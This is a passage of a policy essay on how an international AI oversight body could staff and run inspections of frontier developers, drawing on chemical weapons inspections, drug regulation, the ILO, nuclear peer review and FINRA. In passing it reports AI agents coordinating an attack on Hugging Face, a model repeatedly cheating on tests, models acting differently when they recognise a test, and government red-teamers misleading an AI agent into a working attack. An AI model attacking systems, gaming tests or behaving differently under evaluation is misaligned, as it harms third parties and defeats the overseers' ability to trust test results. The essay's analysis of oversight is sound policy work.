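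The obvious objection is that anyone who can pass these tests will know too little. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable overall estimate of the researchers relevant to frontier AI, with technical staff at the leading companies numbering in the thousands. In an illustrative case, the pool is 10,000 people and the body wants 60 model specialists. If 5% of the pool (500 people) would consider a public salary, and the rules on shares and later jobs put off four out of five of them, 100 remain. The body can then fill its posts, but with little choice of candidates. If only 2% (200 people) would consider the salary, 40 remain, which is too few to fill the posts.

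Nobody knows the true percentages, so the objection could be right. This is most likely in narrow specialties, where a dozen people may understand a technique and half of them work for one company.

Recusal is less of an obstacle if the body recruits from many developers. If it has 30 specialists, six from each of five developers, 24 are free to work on a case about any one of those developers. If 15 of the 30 came from the same developer, half the team would have to recuse themselves from its cases. The body should therefore monitor the mix of former employers as closely as UN agencies monitor the mix of nationalities.

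If a post stays empty, some rules can be relaxed more safely than others. The head of the body could let a recused specialist join a test under supervision, have someone else sign the finding, and publish the waiver. The six-month period could be cut to three. The body should keep the ban on a specialist drawing a salary from a developer, because it stops the company from controlling her career while she judges its products or its rivals'.

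The other obvious source is national institutes, whose staff have already given up company salaries and could start within weeks. But when an American official on loan tests an American company's model, her government may want a particular result. Keeping such officials off those cases would waste some of the best evaluators available. As a compromise, she could run tests in a team with other nationalities, while permanent staff choose the tests and sign the report. Her institute would have to promise not to recall her during a case or question her about it afterwards. It would be hard to check that nobody had questioned her, so the body should show her only those company secrets that it could accept her government learning.

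## What inspected companies contribute, and evaluators placed inside them

An inspector depends on the company she is inspecting, no matter who employs her. Suppose states have agreed to limit the computing power used to develop any one model, and she has to check that a developer's latest training run stayed below the limit. The job logs list thousands of tasks under names that only the company's engineers understand. The company's staff have to tell her which tasks belonged to the run, why one of them restarted nine times, and whether a second data centre produced some of the training data. They also have to supply the electricity records and point out the folders of customer data, which she has no reason to read.

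A company's staff can obstruct an inspector without lying. They can answer only the exact question she asked, deliver 40,000 pages the night before she leaves, or schedule the key interview for her last afternoon. Inspection rules therefore have to oblige the company to help and stop it from using legitimate secrets to hide anything else. Chemical weapons inspectors have the most detailed rules for this.

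### Managed access at a chemical site

Under managed access, inspectors check what they need to check while the site protects unrelated secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention sets out the fullest version for challenge inspections, in which one member state suspects another of cheating and the OPCW sends a team at short notice. The procedure runs roughly as follows:

1. A member state names the site and explains its suspicion. The OPCW's Executive Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection, which takes a three-quarters majority.
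2. The OPCW notifies the inspected state at least 12 hours before the team reaches the country. Within 12 hours of the team's arrival, the state must start recording every vehicle that leaves the site.
3. The two sides settle the boundary of the inspection. The state can propose a different boundary from the one requested, but it must provide some access inside the requested one within 108 hours of the team's arrival.
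4. Site staff brief the inspectors on the layout, the safety rules and the areas they consider sensitive, and the team proposes a plan.
5. The two sides negotiate access to particular places. The state may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers, or limit chemical analysis to whether chemicals listed in the treaty are present. It may ask the team to pick a sample of buildings at random and, in exceptional cases, admit only one inspector to a room.
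6. If the inspectors cannot fully see something, the state must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that it has nothing to do with the suspicion.
7. The team has 84 hours for the inspection unless both sides agree to extend it. The inspectors report what they found and how well the state cooperated.

Managed access does not entitle a company to refuse inspectors, because the company must offer another kind of proof in place of whatever it withholds. For example, a company with a secret catalyst can keep its reactor covered and let the inspectors sample the waste pipe instead. If it offers nothing, the inspectors report that, and other governments can draw their own conclusions.

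As far as the public record shows, no government has ever requested a challenge inspection. The OPCW's experience comes from thousands of routine inspections at plants that governments have declared, where the company knows roughly what the inspectors will ask. This experience is good evidence that inspectors can protect a cooperative company's secrets, but much weaker evidence about a company with something to hide.

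Several of these measures would carry over to AI. An inspector could check a developer's job logs with an agreed program that reports only whether the total exceeded the limit, without reading the logs herself. She could also choose at random which training runs to examine in detail. Covering the equipment would be harder to adapt. In a chemical plant, the trade secrets and the evidence an inspector needs are often in different places, whereas an evaluator who studies how a model reasons may learn something about how the developer trained it.

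### How chemical companies helped to write the rules

In the 1980s, governments negotiating the chemical weapons treaty in Geneva realised that they would have to open civilian plants as well as arsenals to inspection, because many of the weapons' ingredients also have ordinary uses. Trade associations from the United States, Europe and Japan began meeting the negotiators. In 1989 Australia hosted a conference in Canberra for governments and the chemical industry, where industry representatives declared their support for a ban. They had commercial reasons to do so, because Western companies had sold Iraq chemicals that it turned into weapons, and the industry's reputation had not recovered from the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal, which killed thousands of people.

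From the late 1980s, a number of governments also tested the draft rules by running trial inspections at plants whose owners had volunteered. Inspectors used purchasing records, production figures and sometimes samples to try to confirm that a plant was making only what its owner had declared. The company noted which requests threatened its secrets and which only annoyed its staff. The trials gave negotiators better evidence of the burden of an inspection than lobbyists' predictions could.

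Britain ran similar practice inspections at its own military sites, which helped develop managed access. The United States had proposed inspections anywhere and at any time, with no right of refusal. By 1991 it had backed away from this, largely because other countries would have had the same right to enter its secret facilities. Managed access was therefore shaped by the need to protect government secrets as well as those of companies.

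The final treaty includes a confidentiality annex, and its inspection duties depend on how dangerous a chemical is and how much of it a plant handles. In 1997 the main American trade association urged the Senate to ratify the treaty. It warned that staying out could cost its members up to $600 million a year in exports, because the treaty restricts trade with countries that have not joined. Nobody can tell how much stricter the rules would have been if companies had not taken part, but companies that had tried the inspections could tell senators from experience that the inspections were bearable.

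### The biological protocol that failed

The 1972 treaty that bans biological weapons has no inspectors. In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol to add declarations, visits to randomly chosen sites, and investigations of suspected breaches. The chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, produced a compromise text in 2001. That July the United States rejected it, saying that further drafting could not fix the approach. The negotiations then collapsed.

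The American pharmaceutical industry's trade association had opposed routine visits for years, but it was more willing to accept an investigation of a specific accusation if secrets were strongly protected. It had reason to fear inspections, because a drug company may have spent years developing the microbe that makes its product, and an inspector could carry that microbe away on a swab.

Drug companies were probably not the only reason the protocol failed. American officials cited the risk to business secrets, but they also argued that the protocol would not catch cheats, because the same fermenter can grow a vaccine one week and a dangerous germ the next, and a small stock is easy to destroy. They also thought it would endanger American biodefence work and weaken export controls. The government evidently had sites of its own that it did not want to open. That September, The New York Times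 revealed secret biodefence projects, including one in which the CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb.

European companies also had reservations, yet their governments supported the protocol, which suggests that industry opposition alone was not enough to defeat it. The Bush administration would probably have rejected the text even if American drug companies had been neutral. The companies' attitude still mattered, because it discouraged earlier American negotiators from accepting stronger visits, and because no large industry pressed the administration to stay in the talks the way chemical companies had pressed the Senate four years earlier.

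AI developers resemble both the drug and chemical industries. A trained model is even easier to copy than a microbe, so they have as much to lose as the drug companies did. After their recent accidents, they also have reason, as the chemical industry did, to want someone credible to vouch for them.

### The promises of September 2026

Even without a treaty, some AI developers have begun to admit embedded evaluators, who work alongside company staff. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main argument for the practice. Outsiders used to test a finished model shortly before its release, but some of the worst risks arise earlier, while the developer uses the model internally. The danger also depends on how well the company monitors its models and reacts to warnings, which nobody can learn by questioning the model. A model may also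 behave differently if it recognises a test.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked for more than this in June. According to The Decoder, he wanted mandatory third-party testing for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and a government agency that could block or withdraw a dangerous model, citing aviation regulation as his example. On 12 September he published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for slower development, with embedded evaluators as the first step. He committed Anthropic to taking that step on its own. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same day that his company would also embed evaluators, with "employee-like access".

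On 29 September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord at the White House. They promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", NPR reported. A company could keep the promise to work with an auditor by hiring one for two weeks. The accord is voluntary, although President Trump called it "morally binding", according to CNBC.

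This weaker promise has already become useful to OpenAI, which had made a stronger one. When OpenAI announced its evaluators in November, it tied the programme to the White House accord. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the announcement did not mention Altman's pledge.

### METR's six days at OpenAI

Before any of these promises, OpenAI had let outsiders investigate one serious accident. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, it invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, to examine what the agents had done and why. Mother Jones reported that OpenAI gave the team two days on site and then invited it back twice, for six days in all.

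The investigators saw far more than an outside customer could, including records of the agents' actions, reasoning and messages to each other. In late August they published their own findings, which were unflattering to OpenAI. They reported that the agents had coordinated an attack over several days and that hundreds had joined in, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*.

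Three people could not read all the material in six days, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they admitted had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output often missed key details or was wrong. He also said that the field lacks good ways to understand what many agents are trying to do when they work together. More time would have helped with the reading but would not have solved that scientific problem.

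An invited investigator also sees the accident that the company chooses to show her. When California sued OpenAI in November, the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has tested that claim yet, but if it is even partly right, a careful report on one incident could give the public a poor idea of how often such incidents happen. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that METR is now investigating Anthropic's own accidents, again at the company's request.

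### What the two companies have granted

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Anthropic instead shows the evidence to evaluators and lets them publish their reasoned conclusions. It started with the consulting firm Accenture in September and added METR on 15 October.

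Anthropic gives evaluators three levels of access, and METR has the highest, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Like METR, evaluators at the middle level can publish without Anthropic's approval, but they see less. SecureBio, at the lowest level, does narrower reviews and needs permission to publish. "Evaluator" in an Anthropic announcement can therefore refer to groups with quite different degrees of freedom.

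OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Two of them, Apollo Research and Transluce, have published detailed terms. The table compares these with METR's terms at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks |
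| Material | Tools and systems broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Code, data, training results and unfinished versions of models, for agreed claims and periods | A handful of models, selected internal tests, past transcripts and safety documents |
| Conversations | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Employees approved by OpenAI; Apollo can suggest others | Researchers approved by OpenAI |
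| Publication | No prior approval; Anthropic can remove a few kinds of information | OpenAI can remove confidential evidence, but not a finding because it is unfavourable | OpenAI can ask to remove non-public information; no results on internal-only models |

METR's terms at OpenAI are narrower than at Anthropic. It will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. METR can choose what to prioritise within that run, including failures that OpenAI's monitors missed. OpenAI acknowledged that the work would be less extensive than METR had proposed in October.

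The fourth assessor, Goodfire, studies models' internal workings and will write mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire may well make OpenAI's models safer, but an international body could not treat it as a neutral assessor.

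Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes Transluce's access as "not comparable" to that of an OpenAI employee. Transluce will start the pilot in early December and can request more access as it works, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. The two organisations intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

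OpenAI replied to its critics that no standards exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). That is a fair defence of starting with a pilot, but it doesn't explain why Altman promised employee-like access in September. As of late November 2026, OpenAI's new assessors do not appear to have published any results, so it is too early to judge their work.

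### Five conditions and the failures behind them

The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of 18 September predates most of these contracts. It sets five minimum conditions, each addressing a recognisable way an embedded evaluation can go wrong.

To be independent, evaluators should control their own reports, disclose conflicts of interest, and have no other significant business with the developer. Otherwise they may go easy on a customer. Accenture is not independent of Anthropic by this standard. In December 2025 it formed a joint business group with Anthropic and planned to train about 30,000 of its staff on Anthropic's model, Claude (Anthropic, 2025). Anthropic's own criteria in October included financial independence from the company under evaluation, which makes the choice of Accenture harder to defend.

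A developer should embed evaluators from more than one organisation, covering different risks, and let them publish their disagreements with each other and with the developer's staff. This guards against one team's blind spot becoming the official verdict. OpenAI has done fairly well by choosing four organisations, but they mostly cover different subjects, so one will seldom be able to catch another's mistake.

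Readers need to know what an evaluator could not see, or they may mistake a review limited by the company for a full inspection. The signatories would let a company remove only a few kinds of information, such as customer data and critical trade secrets, and only for a limited time. They also want evaluators to be able to contact the company's board directly. Anthropic's categories are customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. OpenAI's agreement with Transluce covers "other non-public information", which could include nearly all of a company's internal information.

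The ban on publishing results about OpenAI's internal-only models is a more serious limit. Apollo argued for embedding evaluators on the grounds that some of the worst risks arise in models the public has never used. Under this agreement, Transluce could find such a risk and be barred from publishing it. The board's Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete report, so a few directors would know. The public did learn of an earlier case, described by Business Standard, in which METR found that an unreleased OpenAI model had repeatedly cheated on tests.

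**Protection from retaliation.** The signatories want evaluators shielded from vindictive lawsuits and from losing their funding after an unflattering report. An evaluator who fears either may choose a gentler method without fully realizing it. A contract can rule out some lawsuits, but it can't easily oblige a company to invite back an evaluator who criticized it harshly.

**Access.** Evaluators should see what the company's own senior risk assessors see, except sensitive data about customers and other third parties, and should be able to speak to staff privately. Otherwise, the company could choose the evidence. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of OpenAI's assessors can read the company's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work. An engineer's complaint in a chat channel may point to a problem that was never recorded in a safety document.

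Apollo cannot publish what an OpenAI employee tells it in an interview unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes it independently. This guards against publishing mistakes and gossip, but it also gives OpenAI a say over whether testimony against it is published. Apollo may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions, so an attentive reader would at least know where to be suspicious.

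### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees who had worked on safety. A spokesperson told CNBC that the three had violated the company's policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed OpenAI had dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been the technical contact for two of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack.

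Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones. OpenAI disputed that account and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and remained committed to embedding them. It announced the four assessors in November. Korbak then wrote that Altman's promise of employee-like access had been an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to drop quietly.

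Both accounts of the dismissals could be accurate. A company can have a genuine rule against sharing certain files, and an employee can break it while telling an evaluator something the evaluator needed to know. Outsiders have not seen the evidence, so they cannot judge whether the dismissals were fair. Fair or not, the dismissals make an evaluator's work harder, because employees who don't know what they may say will probably say little.

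The September letter protects evaluators from retaliation, but its five conditions contain no similar protection for employees who talk to them. An international body would need to add one. It could publish a list of subjects that staff may always discuss with an evaluator, and require developers to notify it before disciplining anyone over such a conversation. The body could then hear the employee's side, and the company could still act against someone who had stolen its secrets.

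### What governments obtain by agreement

Government institutes in most countries also need a company's invitation to test its models, though they can offer more in return. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before and after release, and it has completed more than 40 evaluations, according to Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, where officials can use knowledge about weapons that METR will probably never have.

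OpenAI has voluntary agreements with the American centre and with the UK's AI Security Institute. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the American team used early access to ChatGPT Agent to learn how the system fitted together, and later attacked the released version. The team found two previously unknown security flaws that at first seemed harmless. It combined them with a trick that misled the AI agent to produce an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI is describing its own partnership and had an incentive to choose a success, but the case shows how understanding a system's design can help a tester.

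These agreements centre on models and products. METR's team at Anthropic can also study how the company monitors its models and responds to problems. This small non-profit may therefore now know more about one company's daily practice than many governments do, though the governments know more about what an attacker could do with the model. An international body would need both kinds of knowledge, but classified results are what a government is least likely to share with it.

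### Making a guest into an inspector

Anthropic has compared its arrangement with METR to banking, where regulators keep permanent examiners inside the largest banks. But a bank cannot legally make its examiners leave, whereas METR works at Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to it. Arrangements like this one would have to change before an embedded evaluator could serve an international body.

The body would need a legal right of entry. A treaty binds states, so each member would have to pass a law requiring developers on its territory to admit evaluators, preserve records and answer questions. The law should also set how long evaluators can stay. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release.

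Governments can weaken such a right when they write it into national law. The American law implementing the chemical weapons treaty lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, and it bars inspectors from sending samples abroad for analysis. If other countries copied those exceptions, the OPCW would have trouble investigating those countries. An AI treaty would need to specify which exceptions members may adopt.

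The rules for a right of entry must also specify who chooses the team. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff before they start, and some screening is reasonable when people will handle unreleased models. The chemical treaty's method is better than approval for each visit. A state can reject an inspector when the OPCW proposes adding her to its list of inspectors, but once notified of an inspection, the state cannot remove anyone from the team.

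Evaluators would also need a duty to report to the body. At present they owe their duties mainly to the developer, under a contract, and to their own principles. The developer could ask to keep details out of the public version of the report, but it should have no power to remove anything from the version the body receives. If the developer refused access to something, the evaluators would have to report the refusal and what the developer offered instead, as chemical inspectors do. They would also need permission to warn the body about an immediate danger without waiting for the report.

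Secrecy is probably the hardest problem, because the governments with the most advanced developers would be letting a body that includes rival states inspect those developers. Nuclear inspections partly address this by letting a state keep especially sensitive designs on its own premises, where staff of the International Atomic Energy Agency examine them without taking copies. An AI evaluator could likewise work on the developer's machines and leave the model, the transcripts and any working attack in sealed storage there. The body's members would receive the conclusion and a description of the tests. If a government disputed the result, a few cleared staff could return to the sealed evidence.

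This would protect secrets better against theft than against evaluators remembering them, and a suspicious government could still refuse. It might accept an evaluator from its own country, working beside one from a state that both sides trust. The body would have to find these people in a very small field. Placing six people in each of five developers would take 30, while METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff. Beth Barnes, who leads METR, has said that it struggles to hire enough researchers.

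Employees might tell an embedded evaluator with these powers less than they would tell a visiting researcher. An engineer who talks freely with a visitor may want a lawyer present once that visitor reports to a body that can accuse her company of breaking a treaty. The protection for employees would reduce that fear but not remove it. The body could also let developers report their own mistakes within a few days without penalty, so that they would be better off admitting a mistake than waiting for the evaluator to find it.

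Evaluators who stay at one company for a long time may grow too close to it. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review how it had supervised banks before the financial crisis. Some of the staff he interviewed said that colleagues stationed inside banks had come to see things the banks' way, in one case within weeks. This reportedly happened even though the examiners had a legal right of entry and a public salary. An AI body should therefore move its evaluators to another developer every year or two, even though each will have only just learned how the company works.

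## Companies as members with a say in decisions

Evaluators working for an international body need agreed rules on what to test and what counts as a failure, and companies know a good deal about which rules would work. Some bodies therefore make companies or their trade associations members with a say in decisions, rather than only hearing companies as observers or putting their employees on expert panels.

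The value of a company's say depends on what the members vote on. Helping to draft a laboratory method is very different from voting on a finding against a competitor. The table shows how four arrangements divide these powers.

| Arrangement | Example | What companies help decide | Who has the last word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint rule-making | International Council for Harmonisation (medicines) | The technical content of guidelines | Regulators |
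| Fixed shares of votes | International Labour Organization | Treaties, on which employers hold a quarter of the votes | Each government, which can decline to ratify |
| Membership in technical work | International Telecommunication Union | Draft technical standards | Member states, on treaties and on standards that affect policy |
| Industry body under a regulator | FINRA (American stockbrokers) | Rules and discipline, through a minority of board seats | The regulator and the courts |

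### Drug companies and their regulators

In the 1980s, a company that wanted to sell a medicine in Europe, Japan and the United States often had to repeat tests because regulators there had different requirements. In 1990, the regulators and drug industry associations of all three regions founded what is now the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). The European association, EFPIA, hosted the first meeting in Brussels.

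A guideline goes through these steps:

1. The Assembly of all members picks a topic, on the advice of a smaller management committee.
2. Experts from regulators and industry draft a technical document and try to agree on it.
3. The regulators turn the document into a draft guideline.
4. Each regulator publishes the draft at home for comment, and the experts revise it.
5. The regulators adopt the final text.
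6. Each regulator puts the guideline into effect under its own law.

An early ICH guideline covered how long a drug intended for long-term use should be tested on dogs or other non-rodents. American regulators had often wanted 12 months, while European rules accepted six. ICH settled on nine, with some exceptions. Companies could then run one study instead of two, but a toxicologist who favored 12 months could fairly complain that ICH had lowered the American standard.

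Industry was unusually close to ICH in its first 25 years. The drug makers' international federation housed the secretariat at its Geneva headquarters (PharmTech, 2015). A reform ended that arrangement and made ICH an independent association under Swiss law in October 2015. It also let regulators adopt a guideline without industry's agreement, though experts from both industry and regulators still write the technical content. Members vote only if they cannot reach consensus, and industry members have no vote on final guidelines, according to PAHO, the health agency for the Americas. ICH has since grown to 25 members and 41 observers (Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation*).

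The best argument for copying ICH is that companies supply their knowledge while the draft can still be changed, and regulators can overrule them. But companies, which are members while patients' groups are not, still have a lot of influence. They help choose the topics and write the first draft, and a regulator who wants a stricter text at the end has to reopen work that her own experts agreed to.

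ICH also started with strong regulators. The American drug agency could already refuse to let a company sell its product, and it employed scientists who could recognise a self-serving proposal. Most national AI institutes are only a few years old and have no such power. If they worked with developers under ICH's rules today, they would formally have the final decision but might struggle to write an alternative to the developers' proposals.

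### Fixed shares of the vote

The International Labour Organization (ILO), founded in 1919, gives private groups votes on treaties. Each of its 187 member states sends four delegates to a yearly conference: two for the government, one for employers and one for workers. Delegates vote individually, so an employer delegate can vote against their own government. A treaty needs two thirds of the votes cast to be adopted.

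Under this 2:1:1 formula, employers alone can't block a treaty, because they have only 25% of the votes. But if every employer opposes a treaty, every worker supports it, and all the delegates vote, the workers' 25% leaves governments to supply another 41.7% to reach the required two-thirds. Governments have 50% of the votes, so at least five out of six government delegates would have to vote in favour. This gives employers a great deal of bargaining power when they vote together.

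Employers have also used their position to stop the ILO from examining governments. A conference committee of governments, employers and workers discusses countries that may have broken their commitments. In 2012 the employers refused to agree on a list of cases because they disputed the view of the ILO's legal experts that an ILO treaty protects a right to strike. As a result, for the first time, the committee examined no individual cases that year, not even those about rules that nobody disputed.

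Some academics would go further and give states, companies, researchers and civil society equal numbers of seats in an AI body. An association that oversees private security companies already gives governments, companies and civil-society groups four board seats each. The strongest argument for equal seats is that no group can dictate the result, and that people affected by AI can vote rather than only comment.

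In a body with 20 seats, five for each group, and a two-thirds rule, a decision needs 14 votes. The five company members can't block a decision alone, but they can if two researchers join them. Finding two would not be hard, because many AI researchers have worked for developers, take their grants or would like a job with them. The number of seats each group holds is therefore a reliable guide to companies' influence only if somebody checks the ties of the people who fill them.

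It is also unclear who would choose the civil-society members. At the ILO, governments must pick worker delegates in agreement with the most representative unions, and other delegates can challenge the choice. Nobody has membership lists like the unions' for "people affected by AI".

I think a bigger obstacle is that states would hold only a quarter of the votes. Governments may accept that in a body that gives advice or awards a label, but they are much less likely to give a body with that split of votes the right to inspect a data centre that serves their armed forces.

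### Paying to join the technical work

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies and telecoms standards, has 194 member states. More than 1,000 companies, universities and other organisations also belong to it. Companies that pay an annual fee to join one of its sectors can propose texts, debate them in study groups and chair those groups. Only states vote on treaties. Purely technical standards can go through a quick procedure in which both companies and governments comment. Standards with implications for regulation or policy need member states' approval.

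This makes sense for a telephone network, where a manufacturer's engineer can show that two machines won't connect. Technical work can still have political effects, as is easy to see in the ITU's work on AI. In March 2025 the ITU adopted a standard for benchmarking foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many uses). At a summit in Geneva in July 2026, the standard's backers launched an effort to turn it into a shared testing system. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that a Chinese state-backed academy leads the effort. A coalition that includes Huawei, China Mobile, Thales and the French and Korean governments backs another ITU group, which works on verifying the identity of AI agents.

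Any state or company could have done the same work. Arnaud Taddei of the chip company Broadcom, who chairs the ITU's security study group, complained at the summit that Western executives no longer know what the ITU is. Open membership gives the most influence to the members who submit drafts, much as it does in shipping. A safety body with ITU-style membership could adopt a test that reflects the views of a few diligent companies and one government, even though every member had an equal right to object.

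### Why peer pressure worked in nuclear power

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, a few months after the accident at Three Mile Island. INPO sends every plant a team that includes staff from other operators. The team watches people work, looks for bad habits, and grades the plant. INPO keeps the grades from the public but shares them with the industry's chief executives, so when a plant does badly, people whose opinion matters to its manager know. The industry's mutual insurer takes the grades into account when it sets premiums.

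The political scientist Joseph Rees called nuclear plant operators "hostages of each other". An accident at one plant could turn the public and the government against all of them, so each company had a reason to care about safety at the others' plants. Most American operators in the 1980s were also regional monopolies, so they could show their procedures to engineers from other operators without losing customers to them. INPO continued after some states opened their electricity markets to competition in the 1990s, so monopoly helped but was not strictly necessary.

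Government regulation also backed up peer pressure among nuclear companies. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but it took the government regulator to shut it, in 1987, after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then wrote a scathing report on the plant's owner, and the disapproval of other nuclear companies helped to push out its president, who resigned, and its chairman, who retired early.

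Operators around the world set up a similar organisation, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), in 1989, after Chernobyl. It had less leverage over its members, because they answered to very different governments and some had weak regulators at home. The operator of the Fukushima plant belonged to WANO when its reactors melted down in 2011. Members afterwards agreed to more frequent reviews.

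AI developers share some of these conditions. In June 2026, American export controls led Anthropic to disable two models temporarily, and OpenAI then made significant changes to its next model at the government's request, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Alarm about one company's model can evidently cause trouble for other companies, so each developer depends to some extent on how the others behave.

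AI developers are direct competitors, which American nuclear operators mostly weren't. One developer may gain customers when another has an accident, and a visiting engineer from a rival could learn valuable training methods. Reviewers at the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) broadly agreed on what a well-run control room looked like, but there is no settled way to grade a frontier model. AI developers also have no joint insurer to penalize a developer for a bad grade and, in most countries, no regulator that could close them down. I expect peer review to help developers with shared practical problems, such as sealing a test environment, but to do little about a dangerous model that is making money.

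### FINRA and Google's plan

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private organisation that American stockbroking firms have to join and pay for. It writes rules for them, examines them and can fine or expel them, under the supervision of a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Its board has 12 public governors and 10 from industry.

FINRA has missed some very large frauds. The financier Allen Stanford sold billions of dollars of fraudulent certificates of deposit, and FINRA's own 2009 review found that it had received credible warnings about him years before the authorities stopped him. The SEC had warnings too, so the case is stronger evidence that two layers of oversight can fail together than that industry governors protected a friend.

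Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (June 2026) proposes a similar organisation for frontier AI. Companies would join once they had built a frontier model. The board would include both independent directors and industry representatives, and a federal agency would supervise the organisation and could veto its rules. The organisation would pay market salaries and could base some rules on guidelines from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of developers that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023.

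A month later Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published a personal plan, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Developers would give a standards body access to each frontier model for up to 30 days before release. This would be voluntary at first, but once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. The developers would help write the first tests, and the body would later write its own and keep them secret. Hassabis also suggests the body could coordinate a slowdown if the danger became serious enough.

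The two plans differ in what they would check. Google's benchmarks cover cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Hassabis adds tests for deception and for attempts to get around safeguards, behaviors that seem closer to what went wrong when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Google leaves most other harms to existing or amended laws. Gondwe (2026), in *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*, objects to a company deciding what counts as harm.

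The rules for auditors are the weakest part of Google's plan. Auditors would see a standard, predefined set of documents. The audited company could correct problems before the auditors finished their report, which would go confidentially to the new organisation. The certifier that missed industrial silicone in breast implants also worked from files the manufacturer had prepared. The body Hassabis proposes would at least test the model itself.

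*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) makes the best case for supervised industry bodies whose member companies have a say in decisions. It argues that Congress could give a government agency million-dollar salaries, its own income and quick procedures, but has instead given those advantages to such bodies. Rivalry between developers would also help, because some developer always gains when the body enforces a rule against another. If the body stalled on a rule, its supervisor could write it instead, which gives developers a reason to draft an acceptable one.

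Thomas proposes that independent governors outnumber industry governors by two or three. But on a board like FINRA's, with 10 industry governors and 12 public ones, the industry governors need only two public governors to join them for a majority. He would also require a majority of the industry governors to approve each new independent governor. He wants governors whom industry respects, but this rule would let developers reject anyone they expected to be tough.

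Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), three policy experts, two of whom advised American agencies on AI, raise wider objections in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. They compare industry funding with credit-rating agencies' fees and warn of "composition drift", in which public governors' own conflicts of interest gradually pull a board away from the public's priorities. They would let companies pay for shared testing equipment but allow no industry money to influence the definition of "safe", and they would have separate institutions carry out the evaluations. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, also accepts only a narrow role for self-regulators.

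The Frontier Model Forum shows why supervision of an industry body matters. Its staff can collect good practices that companies wouldn't publish on their own, and its members can warn each other about new ways of breaking safeguards. This makes it a useful source of draft guidelines. But its members fund it, and no agency can order it to tighten a guideline. If a new regulator copied the Forum's guidelines because it lacked staff who could write better ones, developers would indirectly have written their own rules.

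In July the White House was reviewing a plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop for a FINRA-style AI regulator under the SEC. The accord that developers signed at the White House in September kept the plan's role for industry but did not include a supervisor. The companies agreed to meet regularly and develop standards, but National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the document names no federal agency to check on them. As of late November 2026, the United States does not appear to have created the regulator.

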